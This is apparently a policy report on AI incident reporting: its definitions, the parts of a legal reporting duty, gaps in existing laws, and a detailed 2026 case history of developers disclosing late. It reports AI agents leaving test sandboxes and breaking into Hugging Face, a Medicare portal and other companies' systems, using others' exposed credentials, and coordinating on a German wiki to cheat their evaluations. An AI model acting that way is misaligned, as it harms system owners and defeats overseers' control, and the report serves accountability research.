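# Why existing laws miss most AI incidents, and why what is learned from them is not shared

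## What counts as an AI incident, and what a duty to report one requires

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority that an artificial intelligence system has caused harm or come close to it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such reporting systems. They let operators elsewhere correct a fault before it hurts someone again, and some also help hold the responsible company to account. The practice is new for AI. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots, which can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of how nine hazardous industries collect reports. New York has since adopted one too.

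Most public knowledge of AI incidents therefore comes through other channels. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on news stories and outside submissions, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A rising total can mean that each use of AI does more harm, that more people use AI, or only that more of the harm gets into the news (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

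In July 2026, two leading developers and the AI Security Institute, a UK government testing body, each published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own through software tools) acting without permission against real computer systems and people during tests. Events like these have fed the complaint that most AI incidents fall outside any legal duty to report and that companies keep what they learn to themselves, so incidents keep surprising governments and the public. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as an incident.

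### Incident, hazard and near miss

The usual starting point is a set of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, built them on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, and experts and officials deliberated over them for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm count:

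- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The notes to the definition define these categories broadly. Health includes mental health. Property includes money and a company's reputation, while damage to a private person's reputation falls under rights. Misuse counts as use, so fraud with a cloned voice is an incident even if the cloning tool worked properly. Harm can also occur before release, for instance when a developer infringes copyright while training a model.

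A *serious AI incident* is defined in the same way but requires more severe harm: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, and they allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. The OECD therefore classifies near misses as hazards, not incidents.

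Safety engineers make finer distinctions. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) set out four stages on the way to harm. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, such as a model's skill at writing attack software. A hazard becomes a hazardous situation when the system enters an environment where that harm could occur, for example through public release. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. Their example is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms remove before it spreads. In a harm event, the harm occurs. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, and call hazards and hazardous situations "issues".

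So a near miss is a hazard to the OECD and an incident to Wei and Heim. Wei and Heim group near misses with harm events for a practical reason. Testers can find an issue in a laboratory before anything has happened, but a near miss or a harm event shows up only after the system has interacted with its surroundings, and the person who notices may have no connection with the developer. Most official definitions are closer to the OECD's, though. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones and finds that policy documents tend to require harm that has already occurred. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" does so, while California's "critical safety incident" makes an exception for certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. This general tendency is a fair reason to keep *AI incident* for events that did harm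 and *near miss* for those that could have.

Outside the statutes, the term is used more loosely. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The AIAAIC Repository limits the term to an event "that becomes public", so an event that a company keeps quiet does not count. Some scholars define the term by causes and speak of failures or accidents, which leaves out deliberate misuse, where nothing failed. Others, including the OECD, define it by effects. Wei and Heim reviewed 54 articles, laws and existing schemes and found no consensus. One definition included events where AI had brought a benefit.

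The argument with the largest practical stakes is over whether to require reports of near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Another medical estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that covers only harmful events would miss most of the available evidence. These figures are suggestive at best, because nobody has measured the ratio for AI and hospital staff have a long-established habit of filing reports. Still, some older industries already use near-miss data. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules mandate no-blame investigation of near misses, and that the Basel II banking framework uses them as an input to risk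 management. Some scholars would require AI developers to report every incident and near miss, however small, but this would burden companies and the officials who would have to read all the reports. Most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary, and Wei and Heim find wide agreement that companies and employees should not be punished for reporting a near miss.

It is also unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, and whether the same failure in many separate deployments is one incident or many. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries. Six concerned individual people, but another was based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, and the estimated number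 of harmful conversations behind the 12 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Any claim about the share of incidents that the law misses is uncertain for the same reason.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about a defined event within a set time. It has eight parts, and a gap in any of them can leave an incident unreported.

| Part | What the law has to settle | The range of choices |
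|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Which companies the duty binds | Developers, the businesses that deploy their models, or both; all of them or only the largest |
| Event | What has to happen | An injury, a theft, a breach of rights, a near miss |
| Severity | How bad it has to be | Any harm, or only death and catastrophe |
| Knowledge | What the company must know before the duty begins | That harm occurred, or also that its system probably caused it |
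| Deadline | How long the company then has | Hours to weeks |
| Recipient | Which authority gets the report | A regulator with power to punish, or a body without it |
| Access | Who else may read it | Other agencies, other developers, courts, the public |
| Penalty | What silence costs | Fines, prosecution or nothing |

The event and its severity together form the *trigger*, the fact that brings the duty into force. Companies have found ways to avoid triggers. Wei and Heim describe US car makers that faced unclear rules on which safety-defect documents they had to hand over, and denied that defects existed or that the defects were related to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the fault at issue. Several US states' data-breach laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies then did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption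 key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Who must report can matter just as much. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that duties mostly fall on the businesses that apply a model and seldom on the company that built it. A hospital or bank that uses a model can report what went wrong on its premises, but not what the developer saw in its own tests.

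A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and if the reporting deadline runs from discovery, the company may benefit from not looking. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's reporting form has fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it, but does not define any of these, so "end" might mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. One partial answer is to let companies file a short first report and complete it later, as the EU's law does.

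Who should receive a report, and who may see it afterwards, depends on what the duty is for. Wei and Heim separate two aims, learning from past incidents and holding companies accountable, and found that few systems achieve both, since people report less freely to someone who can fine them. American pilots and other aviation workers send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use these reports for enforcement, and the scheme has collected more than two million since 1975. The US railway regulator copied the arrangement, again with NASA as the recipient, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, so having a recipient that cannot punish companies is evidently not enough to bring in reports. There is also evidence for reporting to an authority that can impose penalties. When US states made companies report data breaches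 to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report.

### Four places where information stops

People who say that AI incidents "go unreported" often mean one of several different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

**Nobody detects the incident.** Harm occurs and no one connects it with an AI system, or the people who could make the connection never learn of the harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. These were operational faults in a commercial service, which the provider has good reason to watch closely. Slow or scattered harm to people outside the company is presumably harder to detect. More monitoring would help, but a duty to report would help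 only if it also pushed companies to look for incidents.

**Someone detects the incident and does not report it.** This is unlawful only if a reporting duty covers the event, and better enforcement can address those cases. Incidents outside the duty will go unreported unless legislators widen it or companies report voluntarily.

**A law can require companies to report incidents without requiring anyone to share the reports or disclose them to the public.** Wei and Heim distinguish three terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. *Reporting* goes one way, from a company to an overseer, while *sharing* goes in several directions among parties who trust one another, and *disclosure* goes to the public. Under the EU's AI Act, according to Mengesha and colleagues, reports go to different offices depending on the kind of system, and nothing requires those offices to combine or publish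 them.

**Others receive the information and change nothing.** Reports improve safety only when someone investigates them, finds a cause and acts on it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit routines that turn field observations into new tests, altered interfaces and revised policies. Inaction can also lead to fewer reports, as it did on the American railways, where some companies withdrew from the reporting scheme because they thought it ineffective.

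Comparative work has started to make this distinction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments separately on whether an official reporting channel exists, whether the law requires anyone to use it, whether it covers near misses, whether information reaches other institutions or the public, and whether officials have published records of specific incidents. A country can therefore do well for having a channel but badly on the other criteria.

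### The definitions on four cases

Suppose first that a teenager talks about suicide with a chatbot for several months and then takes their own life. The OECD would count the death as a serious incident if the chatbot led to it, even indirectly, and any dispute will be about that link. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's model reporting form, which eases the problem by offering a choice of links, including direct cause, contributing factor and failure to act. The person filling it in does not have to prove that the death would not have happened without the chatbot. If a statute required a report only once the company accepted a causal link, much would depend on the company's own judgement. It is also possible that nobody has all the facts, because the developer holds the conversations but may never hear of the death,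 and the family may never read what was said.

If a hiring tool used by several hundred employers ranks women slightly below equally qualified men, it breaches laws that protect labour rights, so this is an AI incident. Whether it is a serious one is less clear. No single applicant has lost more than a chance at an interview, so the case for "serious" rests on the OECD's allowance for small harms that accumulate. Schwab and colleagues report that neither California's law nor the EU's has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems borrowed from engineering do not take reports of rights violations. The incident will most likely go undetected anyway, because applicants see only their own rejections and the pattern is visible only to someone with the whole set of rankings.

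Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skill, and a configuration mistake lets the agent out of the test environment and onto a stranger's server. It looks around but damages nothing before staff shut it down. The OECD would call this a hazard, while Wei and Heim would call it a near-miss incident. The OECD's list of harms does not mention intrusion, and an owner who has lost no data or money has a weak claim under "property", though one could argue that the unauthorized entry was itself a harm. The developer has logs of what happened, but the server's owner may have noticed nothing. Whether the developer must tell anyone depends almost entirely on the wording of the reporting trigger, because a law that requires harm would not cover this case.

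In the last case, an intruder steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. The developer has suffered a loss, but the OECD's definition requires harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and copying a file is arguably none of these. The theft is still a hazard, possibly a grave one, because of what the thief may later do with the model. Specialists would call it a security incident, in which an outsider harms the system, rather than a safety incident, in which the system causes the harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that security reports need more information about the attacker and conventionally treat the system's operator as the victim. That convention fits a stolen model badly, because the people most at risk are those the thief might use it against. Sharing the report is also riskier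 than in the other cases, since a detailed account of the break-in could help the next intruder.

Only one of the four events, the death, is a serious incident on a plain reading of the OECD's text. The escape and the theft may not count as incidents, although they would most interest a government worried about powerful AI.

### The claim in four premises

The complaint about existing law rests on four premises, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. They cover reporting and sharing, but not detection by companies or action by governments. A wider duty to report will produce few reports if companies do not detect incidents, and more reports will not keep governments from being surprised if they do not act on them.

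1. **The law leaves most AI incidents outside any reporting duty.** Mengesha and colleagues come near to saying this when they write that existing mandates leave out "the vast majority of global AI deployments". Deployments are not incidents, however, and a narrow law could still catch the worst events if these cluster among a few large developers.

2. **Companies seldom report what they need not report.** This is hard to test, because a successful silence leaves no trace. Voluntary announcements count against it, though an announcement to the public may come late or leave out what an authority would have asked for.

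3. **What companies learn from incidents is not passed on to other developers or to governments.** It could hold even where companies report faithfully, if the reports stay with the office that received them. It could also fail where no duty exists, if developers share information by private agreement.

4. **This is why AI incidents take governments and the public by surprise.** The fourth premise is about causes, and it does not follow from the other three. Officials might be surprised because AI capabilities advance faster than anyone expects, or because they had the warnings and did not read them. To support it, one would need cases in which a report that the law did not require, or that nobody passed on, would have told a government something it did not already know, early enough to matter.

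## How the AI agent break-ins of 2026 became known

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had left their training or test environments and got into other people's computer systems and websites. In each case, the developer, the owner of the system, a government, or an outsider who found traces of the break-in could have reported it. How quickly they did so varied widely. "Not established" in the table does not mean that a company kept the date secret.

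| Case | Agents acted | Developer noticed | Victim knew | A government knew | Public knew, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19 July, after warning signs from late May | By 13 July, from its own monitoring | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's part on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | From May, for about two months | Reportedly weeks before 4 September; OpenAI did not say when | A moderator was deleting pages in June; not established when the site learned whose agents they were | By 7 September, from OpenAI; the European Commission would not say when | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
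| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 11 September, when staff saw the email OpenAI had sent on 10 September | The victim was a government agency; the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| Anthropic's Claude models, four incidents | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | 30 July to 9 September, from Anthropic |
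| Meta's model | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | August, from Meta and CNN |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | 18 September, from Google after a newspaper's question |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff had detected the intrusion themselves, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement, but they did not know whose model was behind it. The company's later timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from 9 July to 13 July, when the security team cut off network access.

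OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, learned of the break-in from that announcement. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own network. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. In its first public statement, published the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did receive the 19 July alert internally, but Hugging Face had published its announcement three days before that alert.

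The announcement came quickly, two days after the alert, but there had been warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced another alert to the evaluation in question, and on-call staff advised that it could keep running. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders in charge of it did not know about the messages or did not grasp what they meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. Some people at OpenAI therefore had relevant information about eight weeks before the public did, though at that point nobody had put it together and the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's systems.

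One outside company, JFrog, did learn something early. On 6 July OpenAI told it about a flaw in its software, which the agents had abused. Software companies have a settled convention that whoever finds a flaw tells the maker, but they have none for telling outsiders that a model has misbehaved.

It is less clear what OpenAI told governments, and when. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office, but neither account gives a date.

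### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language programming site that anyone can edit. From May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to swap tips on cheating in the tests they were taking. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. A moderator began deleting the pages in June. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They shared their report with Reuters, which published its story on 4 September.

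Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) supports this account, reporting the researchers' finding that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. If the agents had been there for roughly two months, as the researchers also found, OpenAI probably knew by about July. This date is inferred from the website's records, and OpenAI did not say what it had known or when.

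OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story appeared. It said the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that hack. It called the incident a case of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions) similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. It promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

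The missing standard is a weaker excuse for OpenAI because two members of Congress asked it directly. After the Hugging Face hack, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to the company to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer. Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to look more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

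A European Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so OpenAI may have filed it weeks before the Reuters story or just after it.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because in November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent reached four government systems in all, according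 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare break-in for almost two months. The company found it while investigating the Hugging Face hack, when it reviewed billions of its earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August.

OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for the public to report security problems. In five paragraphs, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had found and used to read internal files. It said it had no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, and offered the agency a briefing.

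Staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, and began verifying the flaw the following Monday. By 15 September they had confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email was sent. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach the next day at the United Nations in New York.

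Bot Mutiny counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, but it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. On a single calendar, the gap is 83 days. The public learned of the break-in about two weeks after the email, roughly 14 weeks after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for about the first eight of those weeks, then knew for four without telling Australia. The government knew for the last two weeks before the public did.

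Sending the email to a tip-off address probably caused some of that delay. Such addresses are for outsiders who have spotted a weakness, and Services Australia treated the email as that kind of report. Its security chief gave other executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. OpenAI, however, was reporting that its own system had already broken in, and it could have telephoned. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister at the time, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and Altman reportedly did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then.

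Albanese questioned the delay and raised "extreme concern" with Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," it wrote, as quoted in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). It said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in October, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Albanese said OpenAI had been "very constructive and open" since the breach became public.

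The explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's actions in July, when it published preliminary findings about Hugging Face one day after making the connection. An innocent reading is that the Hugging Face attack was a week old and other companies might have needed to defend themselves, whereas the Medicare break-in was two months old. But Services Australia's staff could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, so the portal was presumably open to anyone else who found the flaw during the month that OpenAI waited. A less charitable reading is that OpenAI moved quickly in July because Hugging Face had already gone public. Two cases are too few to decide between these readings.

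### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) mentions three companies whose systems Claude models entered. UK government testers reported another incident, separate from the four Anthropic disclosed.

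CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. Mission Local names Meta among the developers that publicised such incidents themselves.

Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). According to Fischer and Presta, an outside laboratory was running the test. They report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, so the disclosure was hardly voluntary.

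### What companies volunteered and what others uncovered

The dates are precise enough to calculate delays for the three OpenAI cases and to estimate them for Gemini. The Hugging Face delays are counted from 9 July, the date of the first action in Hugging Face's own timeline. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, and counting from 11 July would shorten the delays measured from the break-in by two days.

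| Delay in days | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to developer noticing | 10 | Unknown | About 54 | Not established |
| Developer noticing to developer telling the victim | 1 | Unknown | At least 29 | Not established |
| Developer noticing to public knowing of its part | 2, or about 56 from the first warning signs | Reportedly "weeks" | At least 42 | Not established |
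| Break-in to public knowing of the developer's part | 12 | 96 to 126, depending on the day in May | 97 | Nearly two months |

These cases show that companies sometimes disclose their own incidents. Anthropic announced its incidents itself. On 20 July, a day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, without permission. A week later it added that its models had used other people's exposed credentials on four further services during the Hugging Face incident, and on "a few accounts" in other evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners. The Medicare case is the strongest example, because the agency seems not to have known about the break-in, and Australia might never have found out without OpenAI's late email.

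But companies' voluntary disclosures were often incomplete, and not always because they were hiding something. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review to date had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. The Medicare break-in had happened 40 days earlier, but OpenAI had apparently not found it yet. Its silence a month later is harder to excuse. On 26 August OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face, alongside METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in two weeks before the report came out, and Services Australia did not hear of it until two weeks after.

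Outsiders uncovered only what agents had left in public view. Von Arx and Byrd could find the German posts because the wiki was open to anyone, and about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Volunteers could not have found the Medicare break-in this way. Hugging Face detected its intruder because it had good monitoring, but still could not identify the model. When agents get into a system whose owner is not watching closely, the developer may be the only one able to report it, and others then learn of it only if the developer decides to tell them.

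The complaint's second premise, that companies seldom report what they don't have to, is therefore too strong for these cases, whatever the law required. Companies did come forward in most of them, but OpenAI told Australia a month late, and Google told the public when a newspaper already had the story.

### What the known cases cannot show

These incidents all became public, so they are a poor guide to those that did not. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean that they had nothing to disclose. Within two months, Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins. If Google waited nearly two months before confirming, the wait began in late July, around the time of KQED's warning.

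There are signs of more incidents. Volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds are small, much of the activity has not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. When Axios reported this on 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki incident. In another case from May, OpenAI's models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

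The cases also can't show which developer has the worst record, because a developer that never searched its logs would appear to have a clean one. Half of the rows in the first table concern OpenAI. Its agents may misbehave more often, but the company also searched billions of old runs after July, and outsiders looked specifically for its agents.

The delays in the table probably understate how long such incidents stay hidden, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has revealed. Any incident that began in May and is still secret in December has already stayed hidden longer than every one listed. All the cases also involve agents acting without permission during training or tests, so they provide little evidence of how harm from chatbots, hiring tools or stolen models comes to light.

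## Older laws that cover AI incidents only through some other harm

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to report dangerous model behaviour. In a September 2026 survey of US law, Merken and Scarcella found that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing unless the incident also leaks data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules. Members of Congress have introduced bills to fill this gap, but as of late November no federal law clearly required companies to report break-ins by their AI agents, according to Fischer and Presta.

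Older laws cover some AI incidents. Most of these laws address leaked records, hacked pipelines or faulty medical devices, so an AI incident must be reported only if it also involves one of these problems.

### Leaked personal data

All 50 US states require companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked, and some also require notice to a regulator. The laws typically list the kinds of information that count, such as Social Security, driving licence and bank account numbers. Some states set a deadline, often 30 to 60 days, while others require only that notice come without unreasonable delay. Separate federal rules apply to industries such as health care and finance.

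The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader and requires faster reporting. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The organisation can send details later as its investigation proceeds. An AI agent can cause such a breach just as a human hacker can. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, points out that the GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental access and has never required a human attacker.

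Companies are used to reporting data leaks, but the two leaks described here were not caused by misbehaving models. After an earlier breach that may have exposed its users' stored passwords and keys, Hugging Face informed data protection authorities and the police, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. In November 2025, an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics contractor, took data identifying some of OpenAI's business customers, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the leak, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI API Users' Names, Emails, & More Exposed*.

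Most of the agent break-ins reported in 2026 exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta, so these laws would not have applied to them. A chatbot that encourages suicide or a biased hiring tool can also do harm without exposing any.

These laws also place the duty on the organisation that held the data, not on the developer whose agent took it. That organisation may not know that anything has happened. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations whose systems Claude models entered had not detected the activity themselves. If the models had taken personal data, the 72-hour period would not have started for those two organisations until somebody told them.

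### Losses to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies may not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident. They disclose it in a public filing, so other developers and governments can read it.

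The SEC's rule excludes private companies, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded in July 2026. Google and Meta are, but the SEC defines a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the company's own systems or the information in them. When a Gemini model enters someone else's server, most of the danger is to that server's owner. Google is also so large that such an intrusion would have to be very costly before investors needed to know about it. Annual reports, where researchers have also looked for AI incidents, come too late to serve as a warning.

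The theft of a model's weights fits this rule better. If a thief copied a listed company's most valuable model, the company would have lost control of information on its own systems and would find it hard to argue that the theft didn't matter to investors. An unlisted developer that suffered the same theft would not have to file anything under the rule.

### Attacks on essential services

In 2022, after attacks on the Colonial Pipeline and the software supplier SolarWinds, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require organisations in sectors such as energy and water to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Reports will go to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

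More than four years later, the duty is still not in force, because it depends on a rule CISA has to write. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. In July 2026 it expected to finish by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other organisations may do so voluntarily and can have their submissions protected from disclosure.

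It is unclear whether CIRCIA will bind AI developers. The 2024 proposal covered most larger organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it could cover a large developer. But many commenters asked CISA for a narrower rule, and the final text was not public when it went to the White House, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's note to clients.

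The EU already has a comparable law, NIS2, for essential and important services, including energy, transport and cloud computing. An organisation within its scope must send an early warning to a national authority or emergency response team within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. NIS2 is a directive, so it works through national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. NIS2's definition of a significant incident is wider than most and includes some near misses, because an incident "capable of causing" severe disruption or considerable damage counts even if none has yet occurred.

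Cybersecurity laws protect networks and the data on them, but an AI system can fail without anyone breaching either. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that India's telecommunications, cybersecurity and data protection laws, which cover attacks and leaks, omit failures such as biased decisions and the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. For example, a telephone company's AI spam filter might block legitimate messages, and customers would lose service without any intrusion or data theft. Most of their examples are plausible risks rather than documented incidents, partly, they say, because operators are reluctant to disclose failures.

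### Injuries from medical devices

Medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If urgent action is needed to protect the public, the maker has five working days. The FDA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

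AI software that reads medical scans can count as a medical device, in which case these rules apply. This reporting duty covers more than most. The maker must report harm that the device may have caused, and must report dangerous malfunctions even when nobody gets hurt. But errors can be hard to detect. If software misses a tumour, the patient and doctor may see only an illness that got worse. Some errors become visible only across thousands of scans, each of which looks unremarkable. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that broader reporting of harm in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not properly compare, because it relied on voluntary reports.

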